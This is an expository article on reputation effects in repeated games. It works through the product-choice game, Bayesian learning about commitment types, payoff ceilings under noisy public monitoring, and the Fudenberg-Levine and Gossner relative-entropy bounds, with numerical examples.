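# Reputation under imperfect monitoring, and what changes when people can leave

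## What a reputation is in game theory

In game theory, a player's reputation is what other players believe about its character, based on its past conduct. A firm has a reputation for quality when customers think it is probably the kind of firm that delivers quality. A monopolist has a reputation for toughness when potential rivals think it will probably fight them. Economists modeled this idea mathematically in the early 1980s to explain why a firm would give up profit today to change what strangers expect of it tomorrow. Much of the difficulty since then has come from noise, because customers seldom see how hard a firm works and instead see results that depend partly on luck. Whether steady good conduct is eventually recognized as luck averages out depends on how the firm behaves once customers believe in it, and on whether customers stay long enough to see the evidence.

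### A single sale

The standard example is the product-choice game. *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) uses it to introduce the subject. A firm and a customer choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. The firm chooses high or low effort. The customer chooses either a customised product, which is a good buy only if the firm's effort is high, or a standard one. In each cell below, the firm's payoff comes first and the customer's second.

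| | Customised product | Standard product |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Low effort | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the customer picks the customised product, the firm earns 3 from low effort and 2 from high effort. If the customer picks the standard product, the firm earns 1 from low effort and 0 from high. Low effort therefore earns the firm 1 more whatever the customer does. The customer can work this out and so picks the standard product, which gives them 1 rather than 0 when effort is low. A single round ends with a payoff of 1 each. Low effort and the standard product are the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices at which neither side could gain by changing its own choice alone. Both would prefer high effort and the customised product, which would give the firm 2 and the customer 3, but a firm that expected the customer to choose the customised product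 would choose low effort.

Suppose instead that the firm could publicly commit to high effort before the customer chose. The customer would then take the customised product, and the firm would earn 2. Economists call this the firm's Stackelberg payoff, the most it could earn by publicly committing to an action in advance, provided that customers believed it. The term is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets in which one firm moves first.

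The firm could do slightly better by committing to a mixture of high and low effort. A customer who puts probability *x* on high effort expects 3*x* from the customised product and 1 + *x* from the standard one, so she prefers the customised product whenever *x* is above one half. A firm known to choose high effort two times in three would keep its customers and earn 2⅓ on average. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) points out that mixtures closer to one half push this average towards 5/2. For most purposes, it is enough to consider the simpler commitment to high effort every time, which earns 2.

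### The same firm, a new customer every period

The firm now plays this game repeatedly, with no fixed end, against a new customer each time. The firm is the long-lived player, which is present in every period and cares about its whole stream of profits. Each customer is a short-lived player, who sees the public record, buys once and cares only about that purchase. She therefore has no reason to reward or punish the firm for the sake of later buyers. She estimates how likely the firm is to exert high effort today and chooses the product that suits her best given that estimate.

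The firm weighs the future with a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight on next period's payoff relative to this period's. Its overall payoff is the discounted average

(1 − δ)(u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …),

where u₀, u₁ and so on are its payoffs period by period. The factor (1 − δ) keeps the total on the scale of a single period, so that 2 in every period counts as 2. Consider a firm that earns nothing for nine periods and 2 in every period after that. Its average is 2δ⁹, which comes to about 0.77 if δ is 0.9 and about 1.83 if δ is 0.99. Shirking for ever yields 1. A patient firm would regard the nine lean periods as a good investment, and an impatient one would not.

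In the simplest version, the record shows later customers the firm's past effort. More often it shows only a public signal, such as a review, which everyone reads and which is sometimes misleading. In one of Mailath and Samuelson's numerical examples, the chance of a good review is 2/3 after high effort and 1/3 after low effort. A player's plan covers what to do after each possible record. A set of plans is a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game if each player's plan is a best reply to the others'.

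### Two meanings of the word

Economists use "reputation" in two senses, which Mailath and Samuelson distinguish. In the first, everyone knows what kind of firm it is. Suppose customers can see the firm's effort and buy the customised product until the firm shirks once, then buy the standard product for ever. A firm that always works earns 2 per period. A firm that shirks earns 3 once and 1 from then on, an average of 3 − 2δ, which is no better than 2 if δ is at least one half. High effort in every period is therefore an equilibrium, and it is natural to say that the firm is protecting its reputation.

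But "reputation" here is only a label for one equilibrium among many. The same game also has an equilibrium in which the firm always exerts low effort and every customer buys the standard product, and a sufficiently patient firm can end up with any average payoff between 1 and 2. Customers also learn nothing as time passes. After a thousand periods of high effort, the remaining game is identical to the original one, and the only reason to expect more high effort is that it is part of everyone's plan.

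In the second use, a reputation is a belief about something hidden. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) defines it as the beliefs others hold about a player's unknown characteristics, which they use to predict that player's behaviour. *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024) defines it in the same way, as the opponents' belief about the long-lived player's type. This is the meaning that matters for the claim about steady good conduct, because customers can only learn something about a firm if there was something they did not know.

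### Types, and how customers learn

The usual model has two types of firm. The normal type has the payoffs in the table and maximises its discounted profit. The commitment type plays one fixed action or mixture in every period. In the product-choice game, the commitment type of interest always chooses high effort. The firm knows its own type. Customers initially assign some probability, possibly tiny, to the firm being the commitment type, and they revise it as the record grows. The firm's reputation is the current value of that probability.

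Milgrom and Roberts treat the commitment type as a doubt about the model itself. Observers think they understand the firm's motives, but allow a small chance that it follows some simple rule instead. One can also give the commitment type ordinary motives, such as a taste for good work that outweighs any profit from shirking. The theory requires only that customers do not rule the type out and that the normal type can imitate it.

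Customers revise their beliefs about the firm by Bayes' rule, which is easiest to apply in odds. Suppose they initially see a one-in-ten chance that the firm is committed to high effort, and that for now the only alternative is a firm that always shirks. The odds of commitment are then 1 to 9. A good review has probability 2/3 if the firm is committed and 1/3 if it shirks, so each good review multiplies the odds by the ratio of these probabilities, which is 2. The first moves the odds to 2 to 9, a probability of about 18%, and a second moves them to 4 to 9, or about 31%. A bad review halves the odds, so one good and one bad review leave customers with their initial belief.

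Only the surplus of good reviews over bad ones matters, then. Customers in this example switch to the customised product once they think the firm is more likely than not to be the committed type. A surplus of three gives odds of 8 to 9, slightly below even, and a surplus of four gives 16 to 9, or 64%. A hard-working firm gets good reviews two-thirds of the time and bad ones one-third, so its surplus grows by one every three periods on average, and its customers switch after about twelve periods. If they had initially put the chance of a committed type at one in a thousand, the firm would need a surplus of ten, which would take about thirty periods.

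This arithmetic overstates how much a good review helps the firm, because a normal firm can also choose to work hard. Suppose customers think that a normal firm works hard half the time. Its chance of a good review is then 1/2, so a good review multiplies the odds that the firm is the committed type by only 4/3, and a bad one multiplies them by 2/3. If customers think that a normal firm always works hard, they expect the same reviews from both types, and reviews don't change the odds. Customers can learn a firm's type from reviews only to the extent that they expect the two types to behave differently.

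Customers also need a correct idea of what a committed firm's reviews look like. In *The fragility of reputation effects*, Vong (2026) studies the same product-choice game when customers expect a committed firm to get good reviews slightly more often than even constant high effort can deliver. However small the error, a patient normal firm then earns no more than the most it could earn if customers knew its type from the start, because nothing it does can produce the record they expect from a committed firm. If customers' expectation is wrong but some mixture of high and low effort would meet it, Vong finds that the firm can still build a reputation for that mixture.

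### From the chain store to a general theorem

The theory began with Reinhard Selten's chain-store puzzle. A monopolist faces a finite line of possible entrants, one market after another. An entrant that stays out gets 0 and leaves the monopolist with a profit *a* greater than 1. If it enters, the monopolist can share the market, which gives the entrant some *b* between 0 and 1 and the monopolist 0, or fight, which gives the entrant *b* − 1 and the monopolist −1. In the last market, the monopolist shares because there are no later entrants to deter. Fighting in the second-last market therefore achieves nothing either, and the same reasoning extends back to the first market, so every entrant enters and the monopolist always shares. This is puzzling because common sense suggests fighting early entrants to scare off the rest. Milgrom and Roberts observe that the reasoning would hold even if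 the monopolist had fought every entrant so far, since entrants who are certain of its motives have nothing to learn from its past.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, added a small probability that the monopolist is "strong" and enjoys fighting. This gives a weak monopolist a reason to fight, because sharing a market even once would reveal that it is weak. In their equilibrium, an entrant with *n* markets left to play, including its own, stays out whenever the probability of a strong monopolist exceeds *b* to the power *n*. If *b* is one half, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the monopolist is strong keeps entrants out as long as more than ten markets remain. Milgrom and Roberts found the same pattern in a model where fighting always costs a profit-maximising monopolist money in the market concerned, but entrants are unsure whether the monopolist maximises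 profit or follows a fixed rule.

Both papers worked out the equilibrium in full for one particular doubt, which left open how much their results depended on it. In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Levine and Fudenberg (1989) looked for a lower bound on the long-lived player's payoff instead of solving for everyone's behaviour. The opponents are an endless series of short-lived players who see all past actions without error. If they give any positive probability to a type that always plays the Stackelberg action, then the normal type's payoff in every Nash equilibrium has a lower bound that approaches the Stackelberg payoff as δ approaches 1. The opponents may also consider any number of other types possible.

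Wolitzky and Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, both set out the proof, which is a counting argument, in a few lines. Suppose the normal firm in the product-choice game imitates the committed type and always works hard, and that in some period the customer expects high effort with probability π. The committed type is certain to choose high effort, so when the public sees high effort, Bayes' rule divides the firm's reputation by π. A customer buys the standard product only if π is at most one half, so the firm's reputation at least doubles after each such purchase. If it starts at one in a thousand, nine doublings raise it to 0.512, and a tenth would raise it above 1, which is impossible for a probability. At most nine customers can therefore buy the standard product over the firm's whole history.

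At worst, these are the first nine periods. Imitation then earns the firm at least 2δ⁹, or 1.83 when δ is 0.99. The firm's equilibrium plan must do at least as well as imitation, so the firm earns at least that much in every equilibrium. In general, a firm with initial reputation μ faces at most ln μ / ln π periods in which customers put a probability of π or less on the Stackelberg action. This number does not depend on δ, so the delay has little effect on the payoff of a sufficiently patient firm. For a patient firm, low effort forever, with a payoff of 1, is no longer an equilibrium.

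The theorem concerns payoffs and leaves the firm's conduct fairly open. A normal firm need not work hard in every period of every equilibrium, as long as it does as well as if it did. Wolitzky stresses that customers need not conclude that the firm is committed either. They only have to expect high effort, and they may expect it from a normal firm that they believe is imitating a committed one.

The counting argument works only because a hard-working firm's reputation never falls. With noisy reviews, bad luck can lower it, so Fudenberg and Levine's 1992 extension of the bound to that case uses a statistical argument instead. The 1989 result also assumes that both sides move at once. Fudenberg and Levine caution that in other games, different strategies can look the same from outside. For example, a customer who doesn't buy never finds out how hard the firm would have worked.

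## Why noisy signals make good conduct costly to reward

Suppose for now that customers know the firm is the normal type. It will work hard only if doing so improves how later customers treat it. If customers can see effort, they can threaten to buy the standard product forever after one lapse. They never have to carry out this threat, because the firm never lapses. When customers see only reviews, a hard-working firm sometimes gets a bad one. If they overlooked bad reviews, the firm would have no reason to work hard. They must therefore treat it worse after a bad review, even though in equilibrium they know it worked hard and was unlucky.

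### The ceiling on the firm's payoff

Let a good review have probability *p* after high effort and a smaller probability *q* after low effort. Let *v* be the highest average payoff that the firm can get in any equilibrium of the product-choice game. In the first period of that equilibrium, suppose that the firm works and the customer takes the customised product, which earns the firm 2. Its average payoff from the next period onwards, known as its continuation payoff, depends on the review. Call it *G* after a good review and *B* after a bad one. Then

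v = 2(1 − δ) + δ[pG + (1 − p)B].

Shirking would earn the firm 1 more today, but would lower its chance of a good review by *p* − *q*. The firm is willing to work only if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

δ(p − q)(G − B) ≥ 1 − δ.

The reward for a good review also has a limit. After any record, the players face the same game they faced at the start, so the continuation payoff can't be higher than the best equilibrium payoff (*G* ≤ *v*).

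To combine these conditions, rewrite the payoff equation as

v = 2(1 − δ) + δG − δ(1 − p)(G − B).

The cap means that δ*G* is at most δ*v*. The incentive constraint means that δ(*G* − *B*) is at least (1 − δ)/(*p* − *q*). Substituting both gives

v ≤ 2(1 − δ) + δv − (1 − δ)(1 − p)/(p − q),

and after subtracting δ*v* from both sides and dividing by 1 − δ,

v ≤ 2 − (1 − p)/(p − q).

Two cases remain. If the firm mixes high and low effort in the first period, it must still be willing to work, and shirking still gains it 1 whatever the customer buys, so the same bound applies. If it shirks for certain, the customer buys the standard product and the firm earns 1 in that period, so *v* cannot exceed 1. The ceiling is therefore the larger of 1 and the formula above. Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *Continuous Time Limits of Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, derive the same expression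 for a similar game where the gain from cheating can take any value, and the loss is proportional to that gain.

The loss depends on false alarms, the bad reviews that a hard-working firm gets with probability 1 − *p*. Shirking raises the probability of a bad review by *p* − *q*. If that increase is small, the penalty for a bad review has to be large, and a hard-working firm will sometimes suffer it through bad luck. Two review systems with the same *p* − *q* can therefore support very different payoffs. If 95% of reviews are good after high effort and 65% after low effort, the firm can earn at most about 1.83. If the figures are 35% and 5%, the formula gives a negative number, and the firm can do no better than shirk and earn 1.

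The bound applies to any rule customers might use, including one that judges the firm on its last hundred reviews. Under every such rule, the firm can reach a best standing, which a good review can't improve. At that point, only the risk of losing its standing can motivate the firm to make an effort, and it will sometimes lose that standing through bad luck. Averaging over many reviews does not remove the loss as long as everyone sees each review when it appears.

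### Patience and accuracy

With *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.1, the loss is 0.1/0.8 and the ceiling is 1.875. One way to reach the ceiling is to use a public lottery. The firm works and customers buy the customised product, but after each bad review the lottery has a small chance of ending cooperation. If cooperation ends, the firm shirks and customers buy the standard product for ever. With δ at 0.99, about one bad review in 69 has to end cooperation to keep the firm working. A hard-working firm gets a bad review in one period out of ten, so cooperation lasts about 690 periods on average.

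If δ is 0.999, cooperation needs to end after only about one bad review in 700, so it lasts about ten times as long. But a firm this patient also cares more about the distant periods in which cooperation will have ended. These effects cancel out, leaving the firm's payoff at 1.875. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lectures 5–6*, shows the same cancellation in a two-player partnership, where greater patience allows milder punishments but makes each one hurt more.

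Cripps and colleagues reach the ceiling without a lottery. In their equilibrium, the firm works half the time regardless of its record, which leaves customers indifferent between the two products. Each customer always takes the customised product after a good review, but takes it with a lower probability after a bad one, about 37% if δ is 0.99. The two probabilities must differ by exactly 1/(2δ(*p* − *q*)) to keep the firm indifferent between working and shirking.

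Customers would thus need to know the firm's discount factor precisely. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is a general weakness of mixed play under noisy public signals. It studies equilibria that hold at every sufficiently high discount factor. Without a public lottery, such equilibria almost never involve mixing, unless the mixture is already an equilibrium of a single round. The lottery version above is more robust, because ending cooperation slightly more often than necessary gives the firm a strict incentive to work while reducing payoffs only slightly.

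With the less accurate reviews from the earlier example, where *p* = 2/3 and *q* = 1/3, the loss is (1/3)/(1/3) = 1, which lowers the ceiling to 1. The firm can secure at least 1 by shirking in every period, whatever customers buy, so its continuation payoff must be exactly 1 after every record. A bad review therefore doesn't reduce its future payoff. The firm has no reason to work, and customers know this. The only equilibrium outcome is low effort and the standard product in every period, however patient the firm is. Mailath and Samuelson state the same result for these probabilities.

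The example is at the edge of the region where effort is impossible. According to Cripps and colleagues, a patient firm can earn more than 1 if 2*p* is greater than 1 + *q*. If reviews are equally accurate about high and low effort, they must be right more than two-thirds of the time. At 70% accuracy, the ceiling on the firm's earnings is already 1.25. The ceiling approaches 2, the most the firm can earn in equilibrium when customers see its effort, only as bad reviews of a hard-working firm become very rare. *Efficiency and Observability with Long-Run and Short-Run Players* (1994) finds more broadly that in games with short-lived opponents, a long-lived player's best equilibrium payoff is generally higher when others observe its actions.

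Reviews with two-thirds accuracy support no effort, even though a few dozen of them can distinguish a firm that always works from one that always shirks. Motivating a firm that can change its effort each period is a different task from telling two fixed habits apart. If customers have a small doubt about the firm's type, telling fixed habits apart becomes relevant again, and a patient firm's payoff can rise well above the ceiling.

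### Why two long-lived partners can avoid the loss

The loss arises because punishing the firm destroys value that nobody else receives. Two long-lived players can sometimes transfer that value from one to the other instead. In Wolitzky's partnership game, each partner earns 2 if both work and 0 if both shirk. If only one works, that partner gets −1 and the other gets 3. Suppose first that they see only a joint result, which is good with probability *p* if both work and *q* if only one does. A bad result is equally strong evidence against both partners, so it gives no reason to favour one over the other. If they always act alike, the most each can earn is again 2 − (1 − *p*)/(*p* − *q*).

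Now suppose each partner's effort produces a separate result. A partner whose result is bad pays the other a fine of 1/(*p* − *q*), which is 3 when *p* = 2/3 and *q* = 1/3. Working costs a partner 1 but lowers the chance of the fine from 2/3 to 1/3, which saves 1 on average, so the partner is willing to work. A larger fine would make working strictly better. On average, each partner receives as much in fines as it pays, so both earn the full 2. If they are patient, they will pay the fines, because otherwise cooperation ends. The partners can therefore sustain full effort even though the firm and its customers could not sustain any with equally accurate signals.

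A partner with a bad result can compensate the other without money, by working for a while as the other shirks. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) generalized this idea in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*. A folk theorem shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than they could secure alone. Theirs holds even when public signals are very noisy, if the players are patient enough. The theorem also requires combinations of actions at which no deviation by one player produces the same distribution of signals as a deviation by another. This condition fails in the partnership with a single joint result, because either partner's shirking has the same effect on that result.

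The firm's problem with short-lived customers is different. Reviews depend only on the firm, so there is no doubt about whom to blame, but the firm has no one to trade with over time. A long-lived customer could reward good reviews by sometimes taking the customised product while the firm shirks, which would earn the firm 3. She would accept this because the firm would work for her in other periods. A customer who buys only once would get 0 from this instead of 1 from the standard product, and she would not be around to be repaid, so she refuses. The firm can therefore never expect more than 2 in a period when it works, or more than 1 when it is sure to shirk, so good reviews can't bring it a bonus to offset the punishment for bad ones.

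### When actions and signals come more often

When signals are noisy, faster feedback can reduce the scope for cooperation, even though a shorter wait for the next period brings δ closer to 1. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) compares three changes that are equivalent when players see each other's actions perfectly: a lower interest rate, a shorter period during which actions stay fixed, and a shorter delay before results become known. With noisy signals, a lower interest rate always increases the scope for cooperation, but the other two changes reduce it if the interest rate is already low.

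The product-choice game shows why delay can help. Take *p* = 2/3 and *q* = 1/3 again, but suppose that a website releases reviews in pairs, so neither the firm nor its customers see the first until the second is ready. Customers can then reserve punishment for pairs in which both reviews are bad. Both are bad with probability 1/9 if the firm works in both periods and 2/9 if it shirks in one of them. The expected loss from bad luck still equals one period's gain from shirking, but the firm now bears it once every two periods. A patient firm can earn about 1.5, compared with at most 1 if reviews are released one by one. The firm must not see the first review early, because a good one would leave it free to shirk in the next period.

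The effect of shorter periods depends on whether the news consists of complaints or praise. Suppose complaints arrive at random, on average once a year if the firm works and three times a year if it shirks. Over a very short period, a complaint is unlikely, but still three times as likely if the firm shirks. The ratio in the formula, (1 − *p*)/(*p* − *q*), stays close to 1/2, so the ceiling is about 1.5 however short the period. If the news is occasional praise, customers can punish the firm only when no praise arrives. In a very short period, that is almost certain whether the firm works or not, so punishment would be frequent and nearly unrelated to effort. Fudenberg and Levine show that the best payoff then falls to that of a single round. Abreu and colleagues had found the same contrast in partnerships.

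Much commercial information, such as sales figures, is the sum of many small events. Economists often model it as Brownian motion, a continuous random movement around a trend. If effort affects only the trend, an hour's figures contain much less information about effort than a month's. Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2010), in *The Role of Information in Repeated Games with Frequent Actions*, attribute the difficulty to false alarms, which trigger punishment when nobody has shirked. If periods are a hundred times shorter, the gain from shirking in one period is a hundred times smaller, but a test just strong enough to deter shirking has a false-alarm rate only about ten times lower. Because there are a hundred times as many periods, the players face about ten times as many false alarms a year. As periods shorten further, the losses from punishment eventually cancel all the gains from cooperation.

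Punishing only extreme results does not solve the problem either. Such results are strong evidence of shirking, but they are so rare in a short period that no punishment available in the game is severe enough to deter it. Sannikov and Skrzypacz conclude that when players act frequently, gradual information is useful only for transferring payoffs between long-lived players, while sudden events can also support punishments that destroy value. A firm with short-lived customers can be motivated only by punishments that destroy value. Fudenberg and Levine find that if such a firm is monitored frequently through gradual information, it can earn only the single-round payoff at any fixed interest rate.

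That result assumes that effort changes only average sales. If shirking also makes sales more erratic, extremely high or low sales become much stronger evidence of shirking. In that case, Fudenberg and Levine show that the firm's best payoff approaches the full value of cooperation as the period shrinks and the interest rate falls.

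## What the law-of-large-numbers argument proves

When reviews are right two times in three, a firm whose customers are certain of its motives earns an average of 1 per period, however patient it is. But if customers believe there is even a one-in-a-hundred chance that the firm is committed to high effort, a sufficiently patient firm earns almost 2 or more per period on average in every equilibrium.

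The informal reason is that luck averages out over a long record, so customers who thought the firm might be committed to high effort should come to expect high effort. Fudenberg and Levine (1992), in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed*, turned this idea into a theorem. Applied to the product-choice game, it has four premises:

1. High effort is statistically identifiable, meaning that no other action or mixture of actions produces the same distribution of signals.
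2. Customers initially give the commitment type some positive probability.
3. Signals keep arriving whatever customers do.
4. The firm is patient enough to wait while customers learn.

Identifiability holds in the product-choice game because any shirking lowers the chance of a good review. It can fail when the right action depends on something outsiders can't see. For example, outsiders may see how often a country retaliates without knowing which attacks it detected. A country that retaliates only against real attacks could then look like one that strikes at random. Customers must also know what the signals mean. Vong cites work by Deb and Ishii (2025) in which the same signal can indicate good behaviour in one state of the world and bad behaviour in another, and this uncertainty undermines reputation effects.

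The initial probability of the commitment type can be tiny but not zero, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability from zero. As when effort is visible, the guarantee does not depend on which other types customers consider possible.

Signals keep arriving in the product-choice game because a review follows every sale, and the chance that the review is good depends only on the firm's effort. A distrustful customer who buys the standard product adds as much to the record as a trusting one. The argument also requires that later customers can read the whole record. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022) points out that the standard proofs do not apply if customers remember only recent periods, because they lack some of the information that earlier customers had. It uses a different method to show that in one class of games a patient player can still secure the commitment payoff,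 however short the customers' memories are.

### Measuring a wrong prediction

The proof needs a measure of how badly customers predict the next review. Relative entropy, also known as Kullback–Leibler divergence, serves this purpose. If the outcomes *x* have true probabilities *p*(*x*) and an observer believes they have probabilities *q*(*x*), the relative entropy is

d(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)],

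where the sum runs over all outcomes and the logarithm is natural. It is zero if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

The formula comes from comparing how well the two distributions explain the same data. Suppose the firm always works, so two-thirds of its reviews are good, but a customer expects only half to be good. A good review is 4/3 times as likely under the true distribution as under hers, which adds log 4/3, or about 0.288, to the log-likelihood ratio. A bad review is only 2/3 as likely, which subtracts about 0.405. The average change per review is

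(2/3)(0.288) − (1/3)(0.405) ≈ 0.057,

and this is the relative entropy. By the law of large numbers, the average log-likelihood ratio of a long record converges to it. After 100 reviews the total is typically about 5.7, so the true distribution makes the record nearly 300 times as probable as the customer's does. A customer who expects constant shirking makes a larger error, about 0.231 per review. After 100 reviews, the typical ratio is then about ten billion.

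If the relative entropy *d* is small, the distributions *p* and *q* are close. By Pinsker's inequality, the absolute differences between their probabilities, summed over all outcomes, total at most the square root of 2*d*. In the example, the sum is 1/3 and the bound is 0.337. Relative entropy is not a distance in the ordinary sense, however, because swapping *p* and *q* generally changes its value.

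### The proof

Fudenberg and Levine's original proof uses martingale theory, a branch of probability theory suited to beliefs that rise and fall as evidence arrives. Gossner's *Simple bounds on the value of a reputation* (2011) introduced a shorter method based on relative entropy, which Mailath and Samuelson present step by step. The method is to calculate what a normal firm would earn if it imitated the commitment type and worked hard in every period. The firm's equilibrium plan must earn at least as much.

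Start with the record as a whole. Let μ be the initial probability of the commitment type, and take any sequence of reviews. If the firm always works, the sequence has some probability P̂. Customers think with probability μ that the firm always works, so the probability P that they give the sequence is at least μP̂. The ratio P̂/P can't exceed 1/μ, and its logarithm can't exceed −log μ. Relative entropy is the average of this logarithm, so

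d(P̂‖P) ≤ −log μ.

If μ is 0.01, the right-hand side is about 4.6. This limit holds for a record of any length and in every equilibrium.

The next step divides the error among the periods. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of each review given the earlier ones, so its logarithm is a sum. It follows that the relative entropy for the whole record equals the sum of the expected errors in predicting each review just before it appears. If *d*ₜ is the error in period *t*, then

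E[d₀ + d₁ + d₂ + …] ≤ −log μ.

Customers' total error about a firm that always works therefore has a fixed limit over the entire future, so they can't keep making large mistakes about it.

A customer buys the standard product only if she thinks the chance of high effort is at most one half. Her prediction of the review is then wrong by at least some amount *c*, which depends on how accurate reviews are. The expected number of periods in which customers buy the standard product is therefore at most (−log μ)/*c*, because otherwise the expected total error would exceed its limit of −log μ.

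The last step uses patience. In a distrustful period, a hard-working firm earns 0 instead of 2. No single period has a weight above 1 − δ in the discounted average, so imitation earns the firm at least

2 − 2(1 − δ)(−log μ)/c.

As δ approaches 1, this approaches 2, the Stackelberg payoff from commitment to high effort.

The same steps can describe the firm's reputation directly. After each review, Bayes' rule multiplies the reputation by the probability that a committed firm would get that review, divided by the probability customers had assigned to it. If the firm always works, the logarithm of its reputation therefore rises by *d*ₜ on average. This logarithm starts at log μ and can't exceed 0, so its total expected rise is at most −log μ. This extends the earlier counting argument to a reputation that rises only on average.

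Fudenberg and Levine also bound the firm's payoff from above, and relative entropy gives a quick way to see why. If μ is 0.01, customers initially give the normal type a probability of 0.99. Their total expected error in predicting what the normal firm does is then at most −log 0.99, or about 0.01. A patient firm has little scope to mislead them, so it can't earn much more than 5/2, the limit of what it could earn by committing to a mixture. If customers also think the firm might be committed to working slightly more than half the time, the lower bound rises towards 5/2 as well.

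These bounds apply to the firm's payoff measured from the first period, and the firm may still lose its reputation later. Wolitzky shows that if the firm's action is not identifiable, a patient firm is guaranteed only the payoff it would get if customers chose their worst reasonable reply to some action that produces almost the same signals.

### Six periods or eighty-one

To see how much noise matters, let μ be 0.01 again. If customers see effort, a customer who thinks high effort is 50% likely makes an error of log 2, about 0.69, when the firm works. An allowance of 4.6 covers at most six errors of this size. The same limit follows from Bayes' rule, because each such error doubles the firm's reputation and a seventh doubling would take it from 0.01 to above 1.

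If customers see only reviews, and the reviews are right two times in three, the critical error falls to about 0.057. The same allowance then covers about 81 distrustful periods on average, though an unlucky firm may face more.

The limit of 81 periods is long compared with the earlier example in which customers thought an uncommitted firm would always shirk. There, a firm starting from a 1% reputation needs seven more good reviews than bad ones to win customers over, which takes about 21 periods on average. The limit is higher because it must also cover equilibria in which customers expect high effort almost half the time. In those equilibria, each review moves the firm's reputation less, so customers can stay just short of trusting the firm for a long time.

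The limit on the number of distrustful periods depends heavily on how accurate reviews are. It is about 12 if reviews are right 90% of the time and about 920 if they are right 55% of the time. When accuracy is only slightly above 50%, halving the margin above 50% roughly quadruples the limit.

The table shows the payoff that the formula guarantees to a firm with an initial reputation of 1%.

| Discount factor | Customers see effort | Reviews right two times in three |
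|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.87 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 1.99 | 1.84 |
| 0.9999 | 2.00 | 1.98 |

At a discount factor of 0.99, the guarantee with noisy reviews is useless, because the firm can secure a payoff of 1 by always shirking. The guarantee is useful only when δ is above about 0.994. The initial reputation has a limited effect because it enters through its logarithm. Lowering it from one in a hundred to one in a million only triples the allowance, which raises the limits from 6 to 19 periods with visible effort and from 81 to about 244 with noisy reviews. Wolitzky notes that the result therefore still holds when the initial probability is much smaller than 1 − δ.

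Imitating a type committed to working two times in three would earn the firm 2⅓, but it takes even longer because that type's reviews are harder to tell apart from those of a firm that works only half the time. Mailath and Samuelson put the critical error at about 0.006 when reviews are right two times in three. If customers initially give this type a probability of 1%, the limit is about 745 periods of distrust.

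All these figures assume that customers learn about the firm only from signals of its conduct. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (2026) describes earlier work on the chain-store game in which entrants also receive outside news about the monopolist's type. Because a weak monopolist can imitate a strong one's fighting but not the news about it, each period's news tends to lower the weak monopolist's reputation, and the fixed allowance of error no longer applies. Hu (2014) extended Gossner's method to such cases and found a payoff guarantee that depends on patience, the initial reputation, and the relative entropy between the two types' news. If the news is noisy enough, a patient monopolist can still earn more than the least its opponents could force on it. As the news becomes uninformative, the guarantee approaches the full monopoly payoff.

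### Why reputation matters more when signals are noisy

Noise weakens the guarantee at any given discount factor, but Mailath and Samuelson point out that it also makes reputation matter more. When effort is visible, a patient firm may already earn 2 without commitment types, so introducing a possible commitment type rules out the bad equilibria but needn't raise the best payoff from high effort. When reviews are right only two times in three, the firm earns only 1 without commitment types, so a small probability of a commitment type can nearly double its payoff.

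The earlier ceiling on the firm's payoff no longer applies when customers are unsure of the firm's type. It assumed that a good review could never leave the firm better off than it had been at its best, but now a good review can do so by raising the firm's reputation. A bad review can also do little harm once customers are nearly convinced that the firm works hard.

Noise can help even more when both players are long-lived. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, in *On Reputation with Imperfect Monitoring*, study a game in which two equally patient players each get 1 if the first chooses "top" and the second chooses "left", and both get 0 otherwise. The second player thinks that the first may be committed to "top". If actions are visible, there are equilibria in which the second player chooses "right" for a long time, even though both players would gain from coordinating. If the initial probability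 of commitment is 1%, both players' payoffs can be as low as about 0.18 even when they are very patient, and these low payoffs approach 0 as the probability shrinks.

In these equilibria, the second player avoids "left" because it carries a small risk of a large loss. The first player occasionally chooses "bottom", which reveals that it is not committed. If the second player has chosen "left" at the same time, both get nothing from then on. But if the second player sometimes misreads the first player's action, a rare "bottom" looks like an ordinary mistake and barely changes the first player's reputation, so it can no longer trigger such a severe punishment. Cripps and colleagues show that with any small amount of this noise, even the worst public equilibrium payoff approaches 1 as the players become patient. Short-lived customers do not pose this problem, because threats about later periods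 can't stop them from choosing the best product today.

### Continuous time

A small doubt about the firm's type has an even larger effect when the firm acts continuously and the signal is a trend obscured by Brownian motion. In *Reputation in Continuous-Time Games*, Faingold and Sannikov (2011) study a large player, such as a firm or government, facing many small players who each act in their own immediate interest. If everyone knows the large player is normal, cooperation collapses, as it does when periods become very short, and every public equilibrium gives only single-round equilibrium payoffs. If the small players think the large player might be committed to a fixed action, its reputation can give it a reason to behave well.

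*Reputation Effects and Equilibrium Degeneracy in Continuous-Time Games* (Faingold and Sannikov, 2007) illustrates the difference with a service provider that chooses an investment in quality between 0 and 1, while customers choose a level of service between 0 and 3. The provider's profit rate is the average service level minus its investment. Customers don't see the investment, only the resulting quality, which is noisy. If customers are certain that the provider isn't committed to any level of investment, it never invests, they choose a service level of 0, and it earns 0. If the provider could commit to full investment, customers would choose 3 and it would earn 2. When customers think the provider may be committed to full investment, the payoff of a provider that isn't committed approaches 2 as it becomes more patient.

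The example also shows how the provider earns this payoff. Its investment and its customers' service level depend only on its current reputation. The normal provider invests most at intermediate reputations and nothing when its reputation is close to 0 or 1. Near 0, it has little hope of persuading customers, and near 1, a bad signal would hardly change their minds. If its discount rate is high, it never invests. Even a very patient provider never imitates the commitment type perfectly. If customers expected it to, they would learn nothing about its type from the signal, and investing would not improve its reputation.

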